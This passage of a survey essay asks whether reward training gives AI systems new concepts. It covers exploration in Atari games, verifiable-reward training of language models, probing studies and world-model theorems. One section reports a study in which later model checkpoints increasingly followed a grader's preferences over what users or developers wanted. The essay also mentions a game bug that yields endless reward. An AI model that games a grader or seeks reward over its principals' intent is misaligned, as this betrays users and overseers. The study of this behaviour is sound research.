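Here θ₀ is the parameters before training, and β is 100. The extra outputs must keep matching a scaled-up version of what they computed before training, so the features cannot all shrink to zero. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that InFeR adds no information about the game. Yet with InFeR, a simple agent that otherwise scored zero throughout training made progress in Montezuma's Revenge and, late in training, overtook Rainbow, a more elaborate agent. The simple agent still explored only by taking occasional random actions. Apparently, these actions had been earning some rewards all along, but the original network had lost the ability to learn from them.

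Giving the output layer extra features from a separate random network did not help, so InFeR must work by changing how the whole network learns. InFeR slowed progress in some other games, such as Asteroids, though using a wider network generally reduced the slowdown.

Probes give more direct evidence about concepts. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) took labels such as the player's position and the room number from the memory of 22 Atari games. They trained agents on reward with PPO, a standard algorithm. The agent for Montezuma's Revenge ended with an average game score of zero. Linear probes on its network had an F1 score of 0.07, about the same as always guessing the most common value (0.08). Probes on an untrained network scored 0.68, because random weights can preserve much of the information in an image. Probes on a network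 trained without reward, to recognize which frames follow each other, scored 0.76.

The trained network scored below the untrained one in 20 of the 22 games, so rare reward is not the only reason for the drop. A network that plays well may also discard details that don't affect its play. But the drop averaged 0.35 in the four games where the agent found practically no reward, compared with 0.06 in the other 18. Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary.

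More recent work usually calls the problem loss of plasticity. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as how much more error a network has on a new task than one that starts from random parameters. The problem also affects agents with frequent rewards, most likely because their data and targets keep changing as they learn. Klein and colleagues find that general methods for regularizing networks often work better than remedies designed for this problem.

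The cause of plasticity loss remains unsettled. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) links it to growing parameters, which make each training step smaller relative to the parameters, and reports that raising the learning rate again can restore good conditions for learning features. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) found that the loss was most pronounced early in training in simulated control tasks. If this also holds for games with rare reward, much of the damage may occur before the agent has seen more than a few rewards.

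### Auxiliary tasks and novelty bonuses

When reward is rare, a network can keep learning if researchers also train it to predict or control other things. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) introduced an agent called UNREAL that uses the same features for the game and for several auxiliary tasks. In one task, it learns which actions would most change the pixels in each part of the screen. It can do this well only if its features reflect what its actions affect, such as the position of its character. In another, it sees three frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Half of the training examples for this task contain a reward, so the agent can learn more from a few successes, but it needs at least one.

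On three-dimensional maze tasks, UNREAL averaged 87 percent of expert human performance, compared with 54 percent for the same kind of agent without auxiliary tasks, and it learned about ten times as fast. KataGo's ownership targets also add feedback, but they divide the game's result into parts, whereas UNREAL's task of controlling pixels need not be related to the score.

A novelty bonus goes further by rewarding the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. If a game had few states, the bonus could simply be 1/√n for a state visited n times. Atari screens rarely repeat exactly, so *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) proposed a "pseudo-count" that also rises when the agent sees similar screens. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, used a simpler bonus:

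bonus(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The network f has random parameters that never change, and f̂ learns to copy its outputs on the screens the agent has seen. The error is small on familiar screens and larger on new ones.

Burda and colleagues first trained agents on this bonus alone, without the game's score. The agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. In the best setting, four of five runs reached 6,700 points at their peak, more than the human average of 4,753. The agents scored because keys open doors to new rooms, and they had no reason to keep scoring once opening doors became familiar.

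The agent's target keeps changing as novelty fades, and a network that has lost plasticity may stop adapting to it. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports that agents in a maze without rewards explored more when training periodically moved their parameters partway toward new random values.

### Returning to promising states

An agent that explores at random from the start of each game has to repeat every difficult jump before it can try anything new. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, avoid this with Go-Explore, which works as follows:

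1. The program keeps an archive of the states it has reached, grouping similar ones into cells.
2. It selects a promising cell and restores the game to a saved state in that cell.
3. It takes random actions from there and adds any new cells to the archive.
4. After exploration, a network learns to play from the best sequences of actions. It starts near the end of a sequence, where reward is close, and the starting point gradually moves back.

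Salimans and Chen had used the last step with a human demonstration. On the cliff walk, this makes training time grow quadratically rather than exponentially with the number of steps, so learning a 20-step walk takes on the order of 400 steps instead of a million episodes.

The table compares average scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, another game with rare reward. The amounts of training differ.

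| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, game score only | 2,497 | 0 |
| PPO with Burda and colleagues' novelty bonus | 8,152 | −3 |
| Go-Explore, cells from shrunken images | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, cells from game-specific features | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 |

The highest scores are weak evidence that a system can form its own concepts. In that version of Go-Explore, people chose the features that define a cell: the room and the player's position, plus, in Montezuma's Revenge, the level and the keys. Even the version without these features explores with random actions, so it finds the reward before any network has learned to play. *TopoExplore* (2026) still reads the same information about Montezuma's Revenge from the game's memory.

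An agent may not need to explore the whole game to get a high score. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a bug in Montezuma's Revenge that gives a reward when a player carrying a key hits the skull platform in the middle room of a level. The key eventually reappears in the first room, so an agent could collect this reward forever without leaving the level. The researchers had to write a rule that discards such play.

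Agents that learn from a single continuous stream of play, without restoring saved states, still find these games hard. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, present Wayfarer, which learns skills that each last for many steps. It first learns functions u of the screen that change slowly during play and depend on things the agent can control. It then rewards one skill for raising each function and another for lowering it:

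reward = ±(u(x_{t+n}) − u(x_t))

This reward doesn't depend on the score. When the agent had seen only the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, one skill moved it right and down ladders, and another moved it left along ropes. Both skills worked in rooms the agent had never visited and avoided the skulls there. Lintunen and Machado chose these examples by hand, but they also compared agents with and without skills on ten difficult games. The skills multiplied the median score, relative to human players, by 2.5 and the mean by 1.2. Wayfarer did better in Montezuma's Revenge than the three agents they compared it with, but no better than a human after 200 million frames.

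### Whether these methods support the strong claim

The strong claim is about pressure toward the goal itself. Burda and colleagues' agents learned to collect keys and open doors without ever receiving the score, so pressure toward the score can't explain that behavior, even if optimization produced all these skills and they helped the agents score. AlphaZero's search targets are different because they depend on who wins.

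The failures of agents trained on reward alone don't refute the strong claim either. After about two billion frames, PPO without an exploration bonus reached 2,497 points in Montezuma's Revenge, far more than the first key is worth. It might eventually learn the rest of the game. On the cliff walk, however, each additional step doubles the expected wait for a first reward, and a network that trains only on zero rewards until then may become less able to learn from it.

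The comparison is cleaner in the game Venture, where PPO scored 0 on reward alone and 1,859 with the novelty bonus after similar amounts of training. The bonus keeps the goal and adds more frequent feedback, which is the solution implied by the restricted claim. But Burda and colleagues measured scores and did not probe the two networks to see whether the bonus had led to new concepts.

InFeR's success is harder to explain under the restricted claim, because InFeR added no feedback about the game. Part of the failure in Montezuma's Revenge therefore came from the learning algorithm rather than the reward. Even when the feedback is learnable, training can fail because the network has lost the ability to learn from it.

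Concepts learned from a signal other than reward may also be unsuited to the goal. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a player must save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on easier doors that give an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues found that their bonus gave agents too little incentive to do this. In Pitfall!, Wayfarer learned to cross a deadly puddle, jump over holes and travel underground, but never scored above zero.

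## Language models trained by reward: new skills or old ones recombined

AlphaZero and the Atari agents started from random parameters, so they had to form nearly all their concepts while training on the game. A language model already has many concepts when reward training begins, because developers first train it to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, including proofs, computer programs and advice on how to check an answer. If reward training then improves the model's mathematics, the model may have formed new concepts or only learned to use its old ones more often.

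A program usually assigns the reward by checking the model's answer, so researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes out a solution and gets a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, with no separate reward for the intermediate steps.

In GRPO, a common algorithm for this, the model attempts each problem several times. Attempt i then gets the advantage

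A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

where r_i is its reward, and r̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. If one of 16 attempts is right, its advantage is about +3.9, and each wrong attempt gets about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that such a problem contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. A problem the model never solves is therefore a case of rare reward, like a cliff walk whose end the agent never reaches.

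### Counting successes over many attempts

To tell new abilities from better use of old ones, researchers compare the model before and after reward training using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a test has two problems, A and B, and the two models solve them at these rates:

| Model | A, per attempt | B, per attempt | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
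| Before reward training | 40% | 1% | 20.5% | 96% |
| After reward training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model looks more than twice as good. With 256 attempts, the starting model nearly always finds both solutions, while the trained model finds only one.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reward. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version at k = 128.

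With so many attempts, a model may guess the correct answer despite faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read each model's solutions to the hardest questions it had solved in one set of school mathematics problems. The starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so guessing doesn't explain the result. They conclude that reward training made correct solutions more frequent but added no new kinds of reasoning. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions, did add some.

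However, pass@k becomes less informative as k grows. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large k, even random text would include the right solution. A model that finds a solution once in 1,000 attempts can express it, but this is close to what Carey, following Rey, calls possessing a concept that is not manifest. Raising that rate to nine in ten through reward training is an important change, even if it adds nothing to what the model could express.

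*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models reward training as shifting probability among solution strategies that the starting model already has. Because the probabilities must add up to one, strengthening some strategies weakens others. The paper proves that, under this model, any update that raises pass@1 falls below the starting model at some larger k, with one exception. The theorem explains why the curves cross, but it can't settle whether training creates new strategies, because it assumes a fixed set of them.

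Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, broke the gains down further, using 20 published models and the models they started from. All the starting models already wrote long solutions before answering. Yang gave each model eight attempts per problem and divided the change in pass@1 into three parts:

- **Finishing** is the gain from answering before the limit on the solution's length.
- **Reliability** is the gain from being right more often once finished.
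- **Reach** is the gain on problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the equivalent losses.

When the length limit was tight, finishing accounted for 82 percent of the change. When the starting model had enough room, most of the gain came from reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and only five of the successes held up under further sampling and reading. In another check, language models looked for the step that made the trained model right and the starting model wrong. They identified 26 such steps in a random sample of problems and found all of them in the starting model's other attempts.

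This is strong evidence about what reward training usually does to models that can already reason at length, but weaker evidence about the most it can do. Distillation had already widened the starting models' abilities, and they would have learned little through GRPO from problems they never solved.

### Problems the starting model never solved

Other experiments chose problems that the starting model failed even with many attempts. Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reward training can extend what a model can solve. According to Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, the evidence came from two-dimensional puzzles made of letters, on which the starting model did poorly. Longer training can't help with a problem while every attempt at it fails, so the model probably learned first from puzzles it sometimes solved and then applied the skill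 to harder ones. The gain may also be limited to certain tasks. Yang tested a later version, ProRL v2, on physics at the length limit used in its training, and the whole gain came from finishing within that limit.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, had more control over what their model knew. They invented meaningless names for 25 functions that change a string of letters. One removes repeated neighboring letters, so "tihess" becomes "tihes", and another reverses the string. They first taught an 8-billion-parameter model each function separately. They then hid the definitions and rewarded one copy of the model for correct answers on single functions and another for correct answers on pairs such as f(g(x)). For comparison, they trained a third copy on pairs by rejection fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate its own successful attempts. The tests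 used functions that had not appeared in this second stage.

| Second stage of training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Imitation of successes, pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reward, pairs | 64% | 27% |

Rewarding a model on pairs of functions also helped it with longer chains. On chains of five functions, a model rewarded on both single functions and pairs led the starting model by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024. This is the opposite of the crossover that Yue and colleagues found. On one or two functions, where the starting model already did well with many attempts, the gap shrank as attempts increased, as usual. Yuan and colleagues suspect that earlier tests mixed easy problems with hard ones, which would hide new skills.

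Problems that combined two functions gave usable feedback because the model could already solve some of them. Yuan and colleagues also left out any problem that the model always solved or always failed, since neither kind would have produced an advantage. The ability to combine functions may not have been new, though, because the model had certainly read programs with nested functions. Another language model classified the model's errors on chains of three functions and attributed more than half to ignoring the nesting. After reward training on pairs, those errors disappeared, and most remaining failures came from getting a single function wrong. Training may have taught the model to apply the familiar idea of nesting to functions with unfamiliar names.

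*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result from chains of small algebra problems. Reward improved a model that could solve each part separately on chains of three to five parts only if the model had first seen examples with two parts. The two experiments may be compatible, because Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which their model sometimes got right, whereas a model that goes straight to longer chains may almost never succeed. In tests with *OMEGA*, an earlier benchmark of mathematical skills, rewarding separate skills improved those skills but did not reliably help models combine them.

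Sun and colleagues came closest to changing only the feedback. They adapted *Manufactoria*, a puzzle game from 2010 in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for it, so no model could have seen solutions in that form. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept every tape that contains a given sequence of colors. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of these with 128 attempts each. The researchers then trained it with three kinds of reward:

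| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 if the program passes every test, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Early progress that stopped after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions |
| Share of tests passed, then all or nothing | Under 1% complete solutions for about 450 steps of the second phase, then a jump to nearly 100% |

The model, the puzzles and the final goal were the same each time. Training with partial credit continued until a few of the model's attempts succeeded completely, and the strict reward could then reinforce those successes, as the restricted claim predicts. Labels for intermediate steps had made parity learnable in a similar way. Partial credit alone was not enough, perhaps because a program can pass many tests without using the right strategy.

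A defender of the strong claim could argue that the first version needed more training. Each training step included 768 attempts, so if one attempt in a million succeeded, a success would occur about once every 1,300 steps. More training could therefore work in principle, but until a success occurs, the reward does not push the parameters in any direction.

On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit rose a little and then stalled, and the model never produced a complete solution. Dense feedback evidently wasn't enough for learning there, at least for a model of this size. Sun and colleagues also tried replacing partial credit with practice on easier puzzles. Practice on recognizing patterns of colors led to success on the original family, but equally difficult practice on treating colors as binary digits didn't. So the practice puzzles had to teach a related skill as well as be easier.

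Cai and colleagues used a teacher to help models learn to solve problems they could not solve on their own. In each of three rounds, they chose ten problems that a model first solved after slightly more than 32 attempts and ten that were just too hard for it to solve in 256. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to these 20 problems, then returned to ordinary reward training. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while reward training without the teacher lowered it by 0.5. As with the exact labels in Chomp, the help came from outside the model, so the models may have learned some of their new reasoning from the teacher.

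### Shortcuts that no training text contained

Nobody can be sure that a skill was missing from an ordinary language model's training text. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) solved this problem by training a small transformer from scratch on artificial text. The text consisted of words in a 20-letter alphabet and rules for rewriting them. For example, if the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", then "bae" can become "bc" and then "a". The model saw long chains of such steps, but every step applied only one rule.

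The researchers then rewarded the model for reducing a word to a target letter. Space for the solution was limited, so on the harder problems the model could not apply one rule at a time and needed shortcuts, such as turning "bae" into "a" in one step. The starting model solved none of the problems on the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reward training on only the three easier levels, the model solved problems on the two hardest within 16 attempts.

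Because the researchers knew every rule, they could check each step. The model first became better at applying single rules. Valid shortcuts that combined successive rules became more common after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500. By the end, most of the shortcuts the model used had appeared earlier in training.

The reward checked only the format and the final letter, so a solution with an invalid step could still earn 1. A model trained to imitate its own successes produced many invalid shortcuts, but the reward-trained model produced few. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute this difference to the way GRPO compares a group of attempts at the same problem. Imitation copies everything in a successful attempt, including harmless mistakes, while GRPO also discourages steps that are more common in failed attempts.

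These shortcuts are new in a stronger sense than the combined functions in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, since the pretraining text contained none of them. They still consist of old parts, and the model developed far fewer shortcuts when the pretraining text contained just as many reducing steps but fewer in a row. The training problems probably also let the model progress gradually. Sixty percent had solutions that fit without shortcuts, and each shortcut a model learns saves some space, which should bring slightly harder problems within reach.

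A similar experiment trained an existing 4-billion-parameter language model to simplify logical circuits. The researchers first showed it how to remove one gate at a time. After reward training, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems on four levels that required shortcuts, with 16 attempts per problem. The starting model rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also applied one shortcut it had never needed in training, correctly in seven of nine circuits. It had apparently learned an operation it could extend to a related case, rather than a fixed list of replacements.

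Whether reward teaches a language model new skills or recombines old ones seems to depend on the model's earlier training and the difficulty of the problems. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controlled the text used at each stage of training. According to *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), it found that reward extended a model's abilities only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the problems were difficult but within reach. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that the order of training also matters. Reward applied directly to a partly pretrained model expanded what it could solve with many attempts, while reward after fine-tuning on worked solutions mostly made existing solutions more frequent. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests that there may be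 no single answer that holds regardless of the model's state before reward training.

That is close to the restricted claim. Training by reward can combine known parts into new procedures when the model sometimes succeeds or gets credit for partial success. The strong claim could still be true with much longer training, but none of these experiments shows a model learning a skill from reward while all its attempts earn the same score.

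### What changes inside the network

The experiments so far measured what models write, so they don't show whether the models' internal representations are new. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, when a model stops mid-solution and reconsiders an earlier step. They found a direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary language model, and added it to the activations of a reasoning model built from Llama. This made the reasoning model backtrack more, but adding the same direction to Llama itself did not make it backtrack.

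So the direction existed before reasoning training, but the behavior did not yet depend on it. The concept was already readable, and training seems to have put it to a new use. This is a real change for the strong and restricted claims, because they mainly concern what a model's choices depend on.

However, the reasoning model was distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It had learned by imitating that model's solutions, so reward had shaped it only indirectly. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) found that distillation and reward training teach different things. The study used starting models to reproduce the performance of the reasoning models trained from them. The starting model wrote the text, while rules learned from the reasoning model determined when to push its activations toward a particular kind of reasoning step. If this combination recovers most of the reasoning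 model's performance, training has probably taught the model when to use mechanisms it already had. The share recovered differed greatly between reward-trained and distilled models, so Ward and colleagues' result may not carry over to models trained by reward.

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) describes a broader change. It divided the activations during a solution into a few recurring states and compared how models move between them. Reasoning models moved in more distinct patterns than their starting models, and transferring these patterns to the starting models improved their answers to difficult problems. This suggests that training reorganizes how a whole solution unfolds, but a new sequence of states can still draw on old concepts.

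Researchers could follow the AlphaZero probes more closely by probing Abdulsalam and colleagues' small transformer, before and after reward training, for whether a string such as "bae" can be reduced to a single letter. If the probe worked only after reward training, and changing the activations it used also changed the model's steps, reward would have created a concept in both senses.

### New proofs and judgments about research

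All the controlled experiments above used models with at most 32 billion parameters, but the most striking examples of novelty come from much more capable systems. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The counterexample used ideas from a distant field, and human mathematicians improved on it within weeks, as Quanta Magazine (2026) reported.

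In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and a version of it for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, called the proof's construction completely new.

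These proofs show that language models can do more than repeat arguments they have read. They are weaker evidence that the models have formed new internal concepts. A new construction can result from many familiar steps in an unfamiliar order, and a system that tries many approaches can keep the one that works. AlphaGo's move 37 raised the same difficulty. The model can also use the written proof as a kind of external memory, referring back to a construction it has defined there without having formed a lasting representation of it.

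The proofs also don't show what reward training contributed. To find out, researchers would have to give the same problem to the model as it was before reward training, with the same tools and a comparable number of attempts. To test whether the trained model has a lasting concept, they could give it different problems that call for the same construction, without showing it the original proof. If it solved them, that would suggest it had kept something general, and researchers could then intervene on its activations to test whether its choices depend on what it kept.

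Models do much worse at some tasks that no program can check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers preferred. A human expert would agree with the labels on its 92 pairs an estimated 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In Sarah Wang's rerun, published in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it.

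The two tasks differ in too many ways for the contrast between them to show the effect of feedback. A proof checker can supply unlimited rewards, while expert opinions on proposals are scarce. But a proof is also either right or wrong, whereas experts often disagree about proposals, and models have probably read far more mathematics than comparisons of research plans. The test also has only 92 pairs, so a score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and even the difference between 60 percent and guessing is uncertain. Sun and colleagues' puzzles are better evidence about feedback, because the task stayed the same while the reward changed.

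### Learning what the grader wants

Reward training can also strengthen a model's concept of what the grader will accept, which developers never intended to reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often.

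Pleasing the grader is a proxy for doing the task well, and the two match as long as the grader judges correctly. Knowing what graders accept can earn a little more reward on almost any task, whereas knowing how to simplify a circuit earns reward only on circuits. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

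Højmark and colleagues told each version of the model what its grader wanted, and the training run changed how strongly the model's choices depended on that information. This doesn't show that reward created the concept of a grader, because the model could have learned that concept from text about exams, reviews and software tests.

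## Whether any goal would call forth the concepts it needs

No set of experiments can cover every goal, so the strong claim needs a general argument. The usual one is short:

1. Doing well at a goal requires certain concepts.
2. Strong optimization toward a goal selects for systems that do well at it.
3. So strong optimization toward a goal produces systems with those concepts.

The second premise could mean that training favors the better of the systems it tries, which is true almost by definition. It could also mean that training eventually reaches a system that does well. The conclusion follows only on this second reading, which is often false.

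*Reward is enough* mainly supports the first premise. Silver and colleagues expect many different rewards to lead to similar abilities. For example, a kitchen robot would need to perceive and handle utensils whether its reward measured cleanliness or its user's approval. Another of their examples shows the gap between the two premises. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about predators, so they conclude that it needs innate knowledge. The gazelle needs the concept to survive, but reward during its life can't produce it in time.

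*beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, an essay from the alignment research program MATS, similarly conjectures that selection in general shapes an agent's model of the world so that the model can represent goals that help the agent get selected. The essay adds that any agent smaller than its world has to compress it, so some concepts will be too large to fit. A worm with 302 neurons, for example, has no concept of a job. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) rejects Silver and colleagues' hypothesis altogether, arguing that reward maximization fails to explain knowledge, language and generalization, among other things.

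Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* holds that an arbitrarily intelligent agent could pursue almost any goal, provided the goal is tractable. It claims only that such an agent is possible, not that training would find it, so it doesn't support the strong claim. Its example of an intractable goal is making a cryptographic hash of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible. No concept would help with that, so "whatever the goal" can only mean any goal that some feasible system could achieve.

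### What a competent agent must contain

The first premise has a long history. Many readers took the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) to show that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behavior needs no internal representation, because the world is its own best model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Conant and Ashby's theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that minimizes the entropy (roughly, the unpredictability) of its environment must act deterministically.

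Their own theorem is about agents that can pursue many goals. It assumes an environment with finitely many states, which the agent can fully observe. Every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between them never change. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the workshop and then pressing a button, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent must be competent at every goal up to some depth n, meaning its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate, a measure of regret.

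Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that, for n greater than 1, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 at depth 51 and 0.033 at depth 501. Even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough sequences.

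The proof extracts the model by offering the agent bets. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a door, and we want to learn from the agent's policy how often. We ask the agent to pull the lever 100 times and let it choose between two goals, having the door open at most k times or more than k times. It has to commit to one goal with its first action, and a competent agent picks the one it is more likely to achieve. If it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches about 70, the lever works about 70 percent of the time. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole environment without looking inside the agent.

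Richens and colleagues tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The average error in the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the average failure rate stayed within 4 percent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that randomize their actions, if δ is below one half, and to environments the agent can only partly observe.

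The theorem does not extend to myopic agents, which pursue only goals they can reach with their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even an optimal myopic agent put no useful bounds on the probabilities of outcomes. Such an agent has to know which action is best for each immediate goal, but not how likely any outcome is, so it need not have a world model.

Even far-sighted agents can fail to learn about rare events. If an event's probability P is 0.001, an agent with no failures up to depth 101 could still be off by 0.0045, more than four times P, so it might treat the event as impossible.

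This is good support for the first premise when an agent has many long-term goals, but weaker support for a system like AlphaZero, which has only one. Richens and colleagues note that recovering the environment in full requires knowing how the agent behaves under multiple goals. They also caution that the theorem doesn't show what the agent uses its model for. A huge table listing the right action for every history and every goal would satisfy the theorem, but a probe would find no concept of a lever in it.

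The theorem doesn't support the second premise, because it assumes an agent that is already competent, however it became so. Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. Where learning such a model is infeasible, an agent isn't guaranteed to succeed at long tasks. These results fit the restricted claim just as well. If competence requires a concept that can't be learned from the feedback, as may be true of parity in Nim, training will produce an incompetent agent.

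### Models that fit only the target

An agent with a single goal can manage with a much less complete model. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much less. They start from the Bellman update, which estimates the value of a state s by looking one step ahead:

T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

Here r is the next reward, γ is the discount on later rewards, and v assigns a value to each state. The average is over the actions A that the policy π might choose and the next states S′ that the model predicts. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same update for every pairing of a policy and a value function from those sets.

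Suppose an environment has two states, A and B, and the agent's only action leads to A 70 percent of the time and to B 30 percent of the time. There is no immediate reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If both states are worth 10, the update is 0.9 × 10 = 9. A model in which the action always leads to A also gives 9. The agent can therefore plan just as well with this false model, and matching its target doesn't require it to tell the two states apart.

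If we add a second value function, in which A is worth 10 and B is worth nothing, the true update is 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, but the false model still gives 9. Only a model with the correct 70 percent gives 6.3. The environment hasn't changed, but the agent now has to predict something that depends on the difference between A and B.

Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of adequate models shrinks as policies and value functions are added. With two states, two actions and known rewards, two independent functions and two independent policies are enough to leave only the true model. So how much an agent has to learn about its world depends on how many different things it has to predict. The Hex agent's neglect of dead cells may be a similar case, since a wasted move in a won position didn't change the result.

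A model can also benefit from leaving things out. Grimm and colleagues show that when a model has limited capacity, fitting it to predict every transition as well as possible can miss a value-equivalent model within that capacity. Training toward a goal can therefore produce better concepts for that goal than training to predict everything. This favors the strong claim, but only for concepts that the target depends on.

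MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that learns its own model, is a practical example. The model learns to predict rewards, values and policies, but doesn't have to reconstruct what the agent observes (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *What model does MuZero learn?* (He et al., 2023) found that the model generalizes poorly when evaluating policies it hasn't seen, which limits how much planning with it can improve MuZero's play. MuZero's policy network reduces this problem by steering the search toward actions for which the model is more accurate.

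Value equivalence would lead us to expect roughly this. MuZero's training tests its model mostly on the kind of play MuZero itself produces, so it does little to correct errors about other kinds of play. KataGo's misjudgment of circular groups may have persisted through self-play for the same reason. MuZero's model could also be a poor starting point for a new goal in the same environment, because it may lack distinctions that the old goal never required.

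### Selecting for reward also selects for its correlates

The second premise assumes that selecting for a result produces a system organized around that result. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that it need not. Evolution selected organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on their genes and those of their relatives, but it did not produce organisms that aim at it. Similarly, Turner expects that reinforcement learning will generally not produce agents that aim primarily at reward. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a robot gets reward for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens the computations that recognize trash and move it there, and these need not involve any thought of reward.

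Turner mainly discusses what trained agents pursue, but the argument also applies to the concepts they form. Suppose an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a certain place, and the only red object in its world is there. Selecting for reward then selects equally for reaching the place and for reaching red objects, so training could build either concept. By the same logic, if every way of getting the reward depends on some concept, selecting for reward also selects for that concept. The argument for the strong claim is therefore strongest when the concept has no substitute, and much weaker when something else in training correlates with it.

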